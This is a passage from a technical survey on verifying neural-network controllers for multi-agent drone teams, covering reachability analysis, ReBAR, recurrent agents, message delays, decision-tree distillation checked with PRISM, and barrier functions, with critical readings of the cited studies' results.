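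Bound propagation computes l and u. For example, if a neuron has x = 2p − 3q + 1, and the inputs p and q both lie between 0 and 1, then x lies between −2 and 3. The neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 3, and the next layer starts from that range. If q can't exceed 0.2, x is at least 0.4, so the neuron is always on and the solver needs no on/off variable for it. Narrow input ranges therefore make a network much easier to check.

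Simple ranges don't record how an action depends on the state that caused it. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next position is x + u. The action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so adding the two ranges gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. The next position is actually 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. After three steps, the computed range is ±3.4 and the true range is ±0.125.

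Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, keep the connection between the observation and the network's output by computing two linear functions of the observation, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. They also split the starting set into smaller pieces, because the two functions lie closer together on a small piece. Their method reduced the excess in the computed sets by a factor of five and the computing time by a factor of 150, compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation.

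### Repeating the calculation in closed loop

To follow the closed loop through time, a tool can bound the states after one step and use the result as the starting set for the next. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes this procedure. The tool can also join T copies of the loop into one large calculation and bound all T steps together. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), the step-by-step method needs less computation but gives looser bounds. The bounds loosen because the method replaces the true set with a simpler shape at every step, and the excess accumulates.

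This accumulation is worse for fast controllers. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a higher control frequency usually improves control but shrinks the region that existing methods can prove safe, because each second of flight contains more steps. A safety proof for a slow version of the controller would not carry over to a fast one.

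Two agents can also collide between steps, and a calculation that covers only the steps will miss this. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers the time between steps by alternating two calculations. The first bounds the network's output at the start of a control interval, and the second holds that output constant and encloses the motion throughout the interval.

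A single-agent method can handle several agents if their states are combined into one large vector. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) instead computes a separate set of reachable states for each agent, using its own previous set and those of its neighbours. The main example is a platoon in which each vehicle's network receives its distance error and its speed and acceleration relative to the vehicle in front. For five vehicles, both methods gave the same bounds, but the joint method took 41,025 seconds (more than 11 hours) and the separate calculations took 21 seconds.

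They also computed the sets for nine vehicles, but only for five steps of 0.1 seconds. That half-second is shorter than the 0.64-second message age that five consecutive losses produced in the earlier example. Each network in the model also receives the current state of the vehicle in front, so the result does not cover late messages.

### Working backwards from a collision

In a platoon, the unsafe states all lie on one side, where the gap is too small. Forward calculations have more trouble when agents can pass each other on either side. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) gives an example in which one agent steers around a stationary one, passing on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. The forward method encloses both groups of paths in a single convex shape, which must also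 contain the space between them, where the stationary agent is. The method therefore reports a possible collision, although none of the simulated paths hits anything.

Their method, ReBAR, works backwards from a collision to find every position from which the networks would cause it one step later. In the same example, all such positions lie inside the collision region itself, so agents that start outside the region cannot collide. Whether they go left or right no longer matters, because neither path leads into the region.

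Backward calculations usually start from a fixed obstacle, but here the obstacle is another moving agent. Two agents could collide almost anywhere on the map, so a backward set in map coordinates would cover nearly all of it. ReBAR therefore uses the relative position p, the position of agent j minus that of agent i. The collision set C is then a fixed polygon around zero.

ReBAR-MA extends the method to n agents:

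1. For each pair of agents, choose a set of directions a, one for each side of the polygon that the method will compute.
2. For each direction, solve the program below. Here X is the joint state of the whole team, 𝒳 is the set of joint states that the analysis covers, and f contains the dynamics and networks of agents i and j.
3. The minimum b defines a half-plane, a·p ≥ b, that contains every relative position from which the pair could collide in the next step. Intersect the half-planes to obtain a polygon P.
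4. If P lies inside C for every pair, the team is safe.

minimise a·pₜ  subject to  Xₜ ∈ 𝒳,  Xₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ,ʲ⁾ = f(Xₜ),  pₜ₊₁ ∈ C

The program is a MILP because the networks consist of ReLUs and the dynamics are linear. Safety follows by induction. If a pair starts outside C, it is also outside P, so it cannot be in C one step later. The same argument applies at every later step, so the pair never enters C.

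The induction assumes that the team stays inside 𝒳. It also covers only the states at each time step. In the experiments, each agent moves up to one unit along each axis per step and the collision set is a square two units wide, so a pair could cut across a corner of the square between steps.

Momentum is a bigger obstacle for real drones. Suppose the corridor drones are 1.1 m apart and flying towards each other, each at 5 m/s. Even if both brake at their limit of 4 m/s², they are only 0.14 m apart after 0.1 seconds. If 𝒳 contains this state, the distance of 1.1 m belongs to P but not to C, and the proof fails. It fails even for a controller that always brakes in time, because a set of relative positions cannot exclude dangerous combinations of position and speed. An analyst could enlarge the unsafe set to include every state in which braking is already too late, but this set would have to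 depend on speed. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a weaker result. They repeat the calculation with P in place of C to get the positions two steps before a collision, then three, and so on. A team that starts outside all of these sets is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

### What ReBAR has shown in experiments

In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions. The networks copied the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001. ReBAR computed P in about 11 seconds but did not prove the pair safe, because P extended beyond the collision set. This happened where agent 2 was below and to the right of agent 1, so that their paths to their goals crossed. P also contained positions that two million random simulations had not found to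 be unsafe. These may be rare failures that the simulations missed, or safe positions included because P is an overestimate.

A pair that fails the proof can still use P in flight. Each drone represents its uncertain estimate of the relative position as a polygon and checks whether the polygon overlaps P. If it does not, the drones cannot collide in the next step. The check no longer involves the networks and took 1.4 milliseconds on average.

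For larger teams, Dong and colleagues used networks with two layers of 20 neurons. Analysing each pair of agents took between 200 and 320 seconds, and this time varied little for teams of two to ten agents. The online check took at most 1.6 milliseconds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so one computer would need up to four hours, while 45 computers could finish in about five minutes. However, these networks copied a policy that steers around a fixed obstacle and were not trained to avoid each other. The experiment shows that the computation is feasible for ten agents but does not give an example of a safe ten-agent team.

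Backward methods are still less developed than forward ones. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) say in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that this is partly because earlier techniques scaled poorly. Their algorithms handle nonlinear dynamics, which ReBAR doesn't, and combine backward sets with forward ones.

### Whether checking pairs is enough

Garg and colleagues warned that a guarantee for each pair need not hold for the team. Suppose drones A and B fly side by side, 1.5 m apart, and must stay at least 1 m apart. With no other drone nearby, A flies straight on, so a check of A and B alone would pass. But if a third drone, C, approaches on A's other side, A's network moves it 0.8 m away from C and therefore towards B, reducing the gap between A and B to 0.7 m.

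ReBAR-MA avoids this mistake. Each program contains the dynamics of only two agents, but their networks take the joint state of the whole team as input. The solver can place the other agents anywhere in 𝒳. In the example, the solver would find the position of C that makes A swerve, so ReBAR-MA would not certify the pair. If every pair passes, each pair is safe wherever the other agents are, so the result holds for the team.

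However, the solver may also use positions of C that never occur, such as one that overlaps A. An analyst could exclude overlaps by requiring every pair to be apart at step t, which is valid because the induction already assumes that no pair has collided by then. Each extra requirement needs a few more on/off variables, because being outside a square means being beyond at least one of its four sides. Even then, a crowded team that is safe in practice may fail the test, because the solver can still surround A with neighbours in a way that the real controllers would prevent.

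The argument also depends on the form of the networks. Their input has a fixed length, so adding an eleventh agent requires new networks and a new proof. In a graph neural network like the planner of Goarin and colleagues, A's action depends on messages that C's network computes from C's own neighbours. A pairwise program would have to include C's network too, or allow C's message to take any value within its limits. That planner also multiplies each neighbour's vector by a weight that depends on the same vector, and linear constraints with on/off variables cannot represent such a product exactly. Dong and colleagues give every network a noisy measurement of the whole team's state and leave verification with local observations to future work.

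### Agents with memory

The methods so far assume that an action depends only on the latest observation. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify teams in which each agent has a partial view and a hidden state. Their system has three parts:

- The next state of the surroundings is any member of a set τ(x, a₁, …, aₛ), where x is the current state and a₁ to aₛ are the actions of the s agents. Since τ gives a set rather than one state, it can represent wind or other unpredictable influences without probabilities.
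- Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(x).
- Its network rᵢ turns the observation and the hidden state hᵢ into an action and a new hidden state: (aᵢ, hᵢ′) = rᵢ(oᵢ, hᵢ).

Bound propagation through time treats the hidden states as part of the system's state. It starts with a range for every number in x and in the hidden states, and computes new ranges at each step. These ranges cover every hidden state that a real history could produce, as a safety proof requires, but they can become very wide. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that vary between 0 and 1:

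zₜ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁),  z₀ = 0

The first inner term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. Bound propagation therefore allows z to rise by 1 at every step, and cannot show that z is at most 2 after three steps. But the second term is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at 0.

The exact method keeps the constraints of every earlier step instead of replacing them with ranges. It makes one copy of the networks and their surroundings for each step, links the copies through the state and the hidden states, and passes everything to a MILP solver. Bound propagation helps by identifying neurons that are always on or always off. On one simulated moon lander with a horizon of ten steps, combining the two methods took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the exact method alone. Bound propagation alone gave a conclusive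 answer for only the first two or three steps. An older method, which unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one, did not finish six steps within the 10,000-second limit.

A claim about a fixed number of steps is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether it is true, given enough time. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a solver can settle any finite list of them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do the same for every claim about all future time. A recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that could always determine whether the network's output will ever pass some threshold could also determine whether any program will ever stop, which is impossible.

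Some claims without a time limit can still be proved. The usual method is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no violation, and that the system cannot leave. The ReBAR proof uses the states outside the collision set as its invariant. Hosseini and colleagues found invariants proving that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. For another controller, with one layer of 32 units, some checks ran out of time.

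Hosseini and colleagues' test with several agents is small. Teams of two and four agents have to spread out over the same number of landmarks, and their networks have two recurrent layers of eight units. The test checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, over horizons of zero to nine steps. The computing time grew almost exponentially with the horizon. At ten steps a second, nine steps is less than a second of flight. The task tells agents to avoid collisions, but neither property covers collisions. Every agent also observes the positions of all the others, so the test does not use the method's ability to handle partial views.

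### Treating an old position as a measurement error

None of these experiments includes late messages, but two changes to the model can add them. The simpler one treats an old position as a measurement with a bounded error. A neighbour can move only a limited distance while its message ages, so the error is at most its top speed times the message's age, which is 2 m for the corridor drones with messages 0.4 seconds old. Everett and colleagues and Dong and colleagues already allow measurement errors of any bounded size. A proof that covers every reading within 2 m of the true position also holds when delays vary, messages arrive out of order or some are lost, as long as the controllers never use a position more than 0.4 seconds old.

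The ReBAR experiments allow a position error of 0.5 units. Since agents in the main experiment move at most one unit per step along each axis, this would cover messages half a step old. If messages also contain the neighbour's speed, the method must account for error in that too, which can reach 4 m/s² × 0.4 s = 1.6 m/s. In Dong and colleagues' model, all networks read the same noisy measurement. But when messages are late, agent A knows its own current position and has an old one for agent B, while B has the reverse. Each receiver therefore needs its own error, or the proof will miss cases in which two agents have conflicting information.

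This approach adds no past positions to the state. Its main drawback is that wider input ranges leave more neurons undecided, which makes the MILP harder to solve, and a proof may fail even though the controller is safe. For example, a corridor drone that has slowed to 1 m/s has covered only 0.72 m in the last 0.4 seconds, so the fixed error of 2 m is nearly three times that distance. If the drones are then 1.2 m apart, the analysis must include a reported gap of 3.2 m, at which the network might reasonably speed up again.

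A better bound uses the drone's current speed v. If the drone brakes or accelerates at no more than a, it moves at most vδ + aδ²/2 in δ seconds, which gives the 0.72 m. For a fixed δ this bound is linear in v, so a solver can use it without further on/off variables. Calculations over several steps still overestimate the reachable states for another reason. They allow the error to be 2 m in one direction at one step and 2 m in the other direction at the next, although a real delayed position never jumps like that.

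### Putting the message queue in the state

The second change is to add the message queue to the state. This represents delayed positions exactly but makes the problem larger, especially for fast controllers. For two drones in a plane, storing 0.4 seconds of positions adds 16 numbers to the state at ten steps a second and 160 at 100 steps a second.

A fixed delay adds fairly little computation, because the queue only shifts by one place per step and each network reads the last entry. If the delay varies between zero and four steps, the solver must also choose one of five entries for each receiver at each step. Over ten steps, two receivers have 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, possible sequences of message ages. The definitions of Hosseini and colleagues can represent this, since τ can allow any next age and the observation function can read the matching entry.

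The extra computation is worthwhile only if the calculation spans several steps. In a one-step proof like ReBAR's, the solver chooses the stored positions along with everything else. If the only constraint is that the drone could have flown between consecutive positions, the oldest can be any position whose distance from the current one is at most the drone's top speed times the position's age. This is exactly the set of readings in the error method. The queue improves the result when the calculation also uses the dynamics and networks to rule out impossible histories, which requires including earlier steps.

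It therefore makes sense to try the measurement error first, with the speed-dependent bound. If the proof fails, an analyst can examine the violation that the solver reports. If the violation relies on a jumping position, the analyst has reason to add the queue for the pair of agents concerned, for as many steps as the solver can handle.

### How much published work includes delay

Very little recent work verifies a neural controller in closed loop with an explicit delay. The standard problem definition omits delay. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines a neural feedback system with eleven components, including disturbances, a time step and a set of unsafe states for each step, but the controller always reads the current state.

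*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) does include delays in both the state and the control input. It proves that a single loop is stable, meaning that the loop returns to its resting point after a disturbance. The method first encloses the network's output between two multiples of its input, which are −3 and −2.44 in the paper's example. If the system satisfies certain sign conditions at the lower multiple and is stable without delay at the upper one, it is stable for every constant delay. The check took about 0.00005 seconds. A method that stores past states and inputs, much like the message queue, took 2.22 seconds for a delay of 0.07 seconds and, in a coarser model, could not certify a delay of 0.7 seconds.

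The sign conditions exclude many vehicles because they require that a rise in one state variable never directly pushes another down. The platoon of Gates and colleagues breaks this rule, since a vehicle that speeds up reduces its distance to the one in front. At a fixed speed and radio range, the corridor drones cannot avoid a collision once the delay exceeds a certain limit, so no result could cover every delay, and a proof that they avoid collisions has to use a particular δ.

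No published work seems to prove that a team of neural controllers avoids collisions when messages are late. The nearest practical system checks for collisions during flight and does not analyse the controllers. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes this system and tests it on eight outdoor drones. Each drone regularly broadcasts a box that should contain all its positions and speeds for the next few seconds, along with the box's expiry time. A receiver discards expired boxes and compares the others with its own. A late message is still useful until its box expires, because the box covers where the sender may be now. One full check of the next four seconds took each drone about half a second, mostly for broadcasting. The boxes come from a simple model of the drone's current motion, so a learned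 controller that suddenly changed course could take the drone outside the box it had just sent.

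## Checking a simplified copy of the policy with a probabilistic model checker

Exact calculations on neural networks usually cover only a short stretch of flight, and they allow for late messages without giving them a probability. To estimate the probability of a collision over a whole mission, an engineer can analyse a simpler copy of each network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for simulated teams of three, five and seven drones that exchange messages. They report that a team of five has a 0.3% chance of a collision per mission, against a limit of 1%. This figure describes the copies, and it applies to the networks only if the copies behave like them and the model represents each drone's neighbours correctly.

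### Copying each network into a decision tree

The drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right. It senses targets within two cells and sends one of 128 possible messages to every drone within eight cells. During training, the drones earned 100 points for capturing all the targets and lost one for a collision, so the reward only weakly discouraged collisions.

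A decision tree chooses an action by asking a series of yes/no questions, such as "is the nearest neighbour at most three cells away?" Each series of answers ends at a leaf, which specifies an action. When the questions could use only the 14 raw numbers in a drone's observation, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78.2% of cases. Farooq and Iqbal therefore computed 50 features for the questions to use. Spatial features, such as distances to targets and neighbours, raised the agreement to 89.4%. Adding features of the received messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features of the task, such as the time remaining, raised it to 97.9%. Each tree learned from 100,000 decisions and contains about 1,800 questions, but asks at most 15 of them to choose an action. Farooq and Iqbal measured the agreement on 20,000 other decisions.

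Networks with a fixed list of messages were much easier to copy. For two designs that send vectors of real numbers, Farooq and Iqbal had to sort the vectors into 128 groups, and the trees then agreed with the networks in only about 85% of cases. Checking those trees also took more than three times as long. Engineers who plan to use this method therefore have a reason to choose a fixed list of messages before training.

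### Turning the trees into a Markov chain

The next step combines the trees and the grid into a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Each state contains every drone's position, velocity, current message and some of its recent rewards and actions, as well as the step number and which targets the team has captured. These variables must be enough to answer every question in the trees, because the answers determine each drone's action.

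The chain's two sources of randomness are the drones' starting cells and their occasional departures from their trees. If the network chose the tree's action in 94% of the held-out decisions at some leaf, the chain takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. This models the difference between tree and network only roughly. The network may depart from the tree in the same way every time it meets a certain situation, for example by always stepping towards a neighbour, whereas the chain makes a new random choice each time.

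Farooq and Iqbal trained recurrent networks, which store memory in their hidden states. The chain also drops these states and uses a few recent actions and rewards instead.

### A collision property in PCTL

Farooq and Iqbal write their requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for the probabilities of events over time. The "tree" in this name refers to the branching futures of a system, not to a decision tree. For drones 1 and 2, the collision requirement is:

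P≤0.01 [ F (x₁ = x₂ ∧ y₁ = y₂) ]

F means "at some point", so the formula requires the two drones to have at most a 1% probability of ever occupying the same cell. G means "always", and F≤200 means "within 200 steps". *The P operator*, in the manual for PRISM, the model checker used in the study, defines such a formula as true in a state if the paths from that state satisfy the condition in brackets with a probability that meets the bound.

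A model checker can calculate this probability by working backwards from the end of the mission. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a collision. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and

pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) pₖ₋₁(s′)

where T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. For example, suppose a state leads to a collision with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state with a collision probability of 0.02. Its own collision probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. After 200 rounds, the checker has the answer for the whole mission with no sampling error.

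The formula misses a collision when two drones in neighbouring cells swap places, because they never occupy the same cell at the end of a step. An analyst could cover this case by adding a variable that records a swap.

The 0.3% is also an average over random starting positions, so it can hide a few very dangerous ones. PRISM's check is stricter because, when a model has several initial states, it reports a bound as true only if the bound holds from all of them.

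Farooq and Iqbal attribute the 1% limit to a 1983 advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*. The circular seems an unlikely source for a probability limit for drones, because the FAA's summary describes advice to pilots about collision hazards, training and scanning techniques.

### Adding up the pairs

A chain for the whole team would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal build one for each pair of drones and use the union bound:

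P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs

The bound holds even if collisions between different pairs are related. Five drones form ten pairs and seven form 21. For three drones, a chain for the whole team was small enough to check directly, and it gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs.

The other drones still influence each pair, since they send messages and get in the way. In each pair's chain, the other drones move at random, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 additional simulated missions. These probabilities depend on which of 48 situations a drone is in, defined by its region of the grid, how many neighbours it has and how far away they are.

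Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. With five drones, the team met 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It failed to capture all three targets often enough, and the drones did not specialise in different roles as often as required. Farooq and Iqbal then ran 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks to see whether the results carried over:

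| Property, for five drones | Requirement | Trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision occurs | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

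Some of the results are inconsistent. Another property requires a probability of at least 70% that the team captures three or more targets in the same 200 steps. There are only three targets, so this means capturing all of them. Farooq and Iqbal count the property as met, although the probability in the table is 43.8%.

The distance result is also hard to reconcile with random starting positions. If drones must stay at least two cells apart, as in the example Farooq and Iqbal give, about 17% of random arrangements of five drones break the rule before any drone moves, so the team could keep its distance in at most 83% of missions. Perhaps the drones started further apart, or the result describes a single pair.

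### Whether the result applies to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal prove a bound that connects the trees to the networks:

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the probability that the tree and the network disagree at a step. Both produce the same flight until their first disagreement, which happens within H steps with probability at most Hε. The bound assumes that every disagreement leads to a collision. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound provides no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

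The trees would have to be much better for this bound to be useful. To get from 0.3% to a proven 1%, ε could be at most 0.007/200 = 0.000035, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions. Five drones make five decisions in each step, so the whole team would need a rate closer to one in 143,000. A test on 20,000 decisions could not establish either rate, even if it found no disagreements.

The case for the networks therefore rests on the simulations, where they did slightly better than the trees on every property in the table. The safety results differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal say these differences lie within their 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than its listed interval. For collisions, the difference is 0.1 points and the interval is ±0.09. The differences are probably real, but they are small, and the networks were safer than the trees.

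But the simulations would support the collision claim without the trees, since the networks themselves collided in only 0.2% of episodes. The trees are more useful for finding out which situations are dangerous and which features influence the drones' decisions. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest using them to recheck safety for new starting positions without training new trees. However, they measured the agreement only for the original starting positions, so new positions would still require new simulations.

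A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which one copy of a policy rarely disagrees with the original but loses the entire reward because it does so at a crucial moment, while another disagrees often and loses almost nothing. Their method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, whereas Farooq and Iqbal count all disagreements equally.

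They do report that only 7% of disagreements occur within two cells of another drone. But safety depends on how often the tree is wrong when drones are that close, and that rate varies with the share of decisions they make at that distance. If the share is 20%, the tree is wrong in about 0.7% of those decisions, and if it is 2%, the tree is wrong in about 7% of them.

### Errors in the neighbour models

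The union bound is valid only if the probability for each pair is correct or too high. The estimated behaviour of the neighbours could make it too low, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim otherwise. To test the effect, they assume an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair and write that the total stays well below 1%. But a team of seven drones has 21 pairs, so the errors could add 1.68 points to the computed collision probability of 0.41%, for a total of 2.09%. Even for five drones, ten errors of 0.08 points would raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1%.

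This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the 0.08 points came from a change in the whole team's collision result when the researchers halved the data. Applying it once to the total would leave both teams below the limit. However, the error could be larger than 0.08 points, because the neighbour models could be wrong in ways that more data would not reveal, for example if 48 situations are too few to describe how drones react to each other.

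Larger teams have less room for error. If each pair of drones has a collision probability of 0.03%, the total across all pairs is 0.84% for eight drones and 1.08% for nine, so a team of nine fails even before allowing for any error.

### Ways to strengthen the argument

Farooq and Iqbal propose two improvements. The first is to use interval Markov chains, in which each estimated probability becomes a range. If a neighbour turns left with a probability between 0.10 and 0.15, the checker uses whichever value makes a collision most likely. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes how to compute this maximum collision probability. The study used PRISM 4.7, which lacks this feature because it first appeared in version 4.8.

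Farooq and Iqbal expect ranges 0.03 to 0.05 wide, which would raise the collision probability for five drones to about 0.8%. This looks optimistic. They plan to use 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard range for a probability estimated from counts, and have a median of 87 samples per situation. With 87 samples, the range is 0.059 wide for an action that never occurred and about 0.28 wide for one that occurred half the time. Wider ranges could easily push the collision probability above 1%. Ranges for the neighbours also don't account for differences between a drone's tree and its network.

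The second proposal is to use contracts between agents. A contract might require that a drone within three cells of another send an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9. The analyst would prove that each drone fulfils its contract if the others fulfil theirs, then use the contracts in place of the estimated behaviour. If messages can be late, the contract must also specify when they arrive.

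*Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) presents a method for computing certified bounds for teams of agents when the model's probabilities are uncertain. On a benchmark with four agents, it used orders of magnitude less memory than an earlier interval method. However, it designs a new controller instead of checking a trained one, and it assumes that the agents' movements do not directly affect each other.

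Another option is to use the trees themselves to control the drones, which removes the gap between copy and network. Bastani and colleagues intended their trees for this purpose, and *VESPA* (2026) likewise verifies and adapts the tree that will be in control. Farooq and Iqbal's trees may not be suitable, because they most often test the distance to the nearest target. The chain computes this distance from the true positions of all targets, but a real drone senses targets only within two cells.

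*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does not use the trees. Its method runs the networks in each state to get their actions, adds the possible next states to the chain, and repeats this until no new states appear. In 47 seconds, it computed a collision probability of 36% for three agents collecting coins on a 4 by 4 grid. This result applies to the networks themselves, but the agents take turns and see the whole grid. For recurrent networks, the chain would also have to include their hidden states, which could make it far larger.

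### Adding a delay of one or two steps

In the study, messages arrive in the same step the drones send them. If they arrived one step later, the chain would have to store each drone's previous message as well as its current one. A two-step delay would require two previous messages. Gao and colleagues proved that storing the messages in transit is enough to make the delayed system a Markov process again. Because the chain already stores the drones' last five actions, its state also determines whether they were in range when a message left.

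Each stored message has 128 possible values, so every step of delay multiplies the number of combinations for a pair by 128² = 16,384. Most combinations never occur, and the checker builds only the states that the drones can reach. Farooq and Iqbal report about 160,000 of these per pair. Starting from their figures, the largest possible sizes are:

| Message delay | All combinations for a pair | Upper limit on reachable states |
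|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 × 10¹⁵ | 160,000 |
| One step | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Two steps | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹³ |

The real increase should be much smaller, because a drone's recent movements limit which messages it could have sent. If three previous messages were possible for each drone at each step, a one-step delay would give 1.4 million states and a two-step delay 13 million. The largest model in the study had 9.87 million states and needed 12.4 GB of memory, so a two-step delay might just be manageable.

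The starting figure of 160,000 may be too low, however. It equals the number of ways to place two drones on 400 cells, so it does not account for different messages, velocities or step numbers. A chain with all the variables that Farooq and Iqbal list should be considerably larger, even without delay.

The trees' features would have to change too. The chain currently counts a drone's neighbours from their true positions. If an engineer delayed the messages but didn't change this count, the simulated drone's count would rise as soon as a neighbour came into range, while the real drone's would rise only once a message arrived. The check could then miss collisions caused by the delay. The count should include only neighbours whose messages have arrived. If the delay varies, the trees also need the message age as a feature, since the same message can call for different actions when it is new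 and when it is two steps old.

The engineer would then have to train new trees on flights with late messages and measure their agreement again. The neighbour models would also need more data, because distinguishing three message ages would turn 48 situations into 144. The same number of missions would then provide a median of roughly 29 samples per situation instead of 87.

Random delays and losses are easy to represent in a Markov chain. Adding the Gilbert–Elliott model's good or bad state for each direction of a link multiplies the number of states for a pair by at most four. The checker can then calculate the effect of loss bursts exactly within the model, including rare long bursts that a simulation might never produce.

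### Checking an abstract model before training

Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning checks a simple model first, then restricts what the agents can learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) tests this method on two simulated robots that patrol a nuclear plant. The abstract model includes the rooms, number of visits, battery use and radiation risk, but not the robots' detailed movements. A model checker finds a plan that meets the PCTL requirements, and the robots then learn within that plan. Riley and colleagues caution that the guarantees may fail if the abstract model leaves out something important.

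*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) builds the abstract model automatically and proves that certain PCTL properties hold in it exactly when they hold in the detailed model. In the paper's test, three agents collected flags while avoiding cameras. Only one of 1,000 abstract plans met all the requirements, and during training a shield blocked any action that did not fit this plan. Agents trained without the shield reached an unsafe state in 61% of episodes.

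El Mqirmi and colleagues switch the shield off after training, so safety then depends on how well the networks have learned the plan. Their method also requires all agents to finish one stage of the plan before any begins the next, which would be difficult to coordinate with late messages. Their proof excludes properties with a step limit, so it does not cover a claim such as "no collision within 200 steps".

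## Barrier functions learned with the controller

A barrier function can prove a team safe for all future time without computing any trajectory. The proof only needs a limit on how fast the function's value may fall. Researchers now train neural networks to act as barrier functions, usually together with the controller. But training enforces the limit only on sampled states, and most of the theory assumes that each agent knows where its neighbours are now.

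### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a function of the state x that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes when the controller applies action u. Then h is a barrier function if, in every state, some permitted action satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the controller always meets the condition, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

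For the two corridor drones, the distance left over after both have braked to a stop is a suitable function:

h = g − D − v²/a

Here g is the gap, D the smallest permitted distance, v the speed of each drone and a its hardest braking. If both drones brake at a rate b, then ḣ = −2v(1 − b/a). Full braking makes ḣ zero, so a permitted action exists whenever h is not negative. The condition requires the drones to start braking once h falls below 2v/α. At 5 m/s, this threshold is 10 m if α is 1 per second and 1 m if α is 10 per second.

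*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) tested this constant, α, in simulation and found little difference between 0.1 and 10. At 0.01 fewer agents reached their goals, and at 100 more of them collided. One possible reason for the collisions is that braking starts too late for the simulator's 0.03-second steps. In the corridor, drones with α at 100 would not brake until 0.1 m was left, and they would cover that distance in 0.01 seconds.

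### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier function can also correct another controller. If that controller proposes an action ū, the corrected action is the solution of

minimise ‖u − ū‖²  subject to  ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x) and the limits on u

A proposal that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Suppose the corridor drones are 9 m apart, at full speed and with current information, so that h is 1.75 m. If α is 1, they must brake at at least 3.3 m/s². A proposal to brake at 2 m/s² becomes 3.3 m/s², and a proposal to brake at 3.5 m/s² stays as it is.

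When the action enters the dynamics linearly and its limits are linear inequalities, this is a quadratic program, which a solver can handle many times a second. Engineers can run it in flight as a filter or use its solutions to train a network.

### One barrier for each neighbourhood

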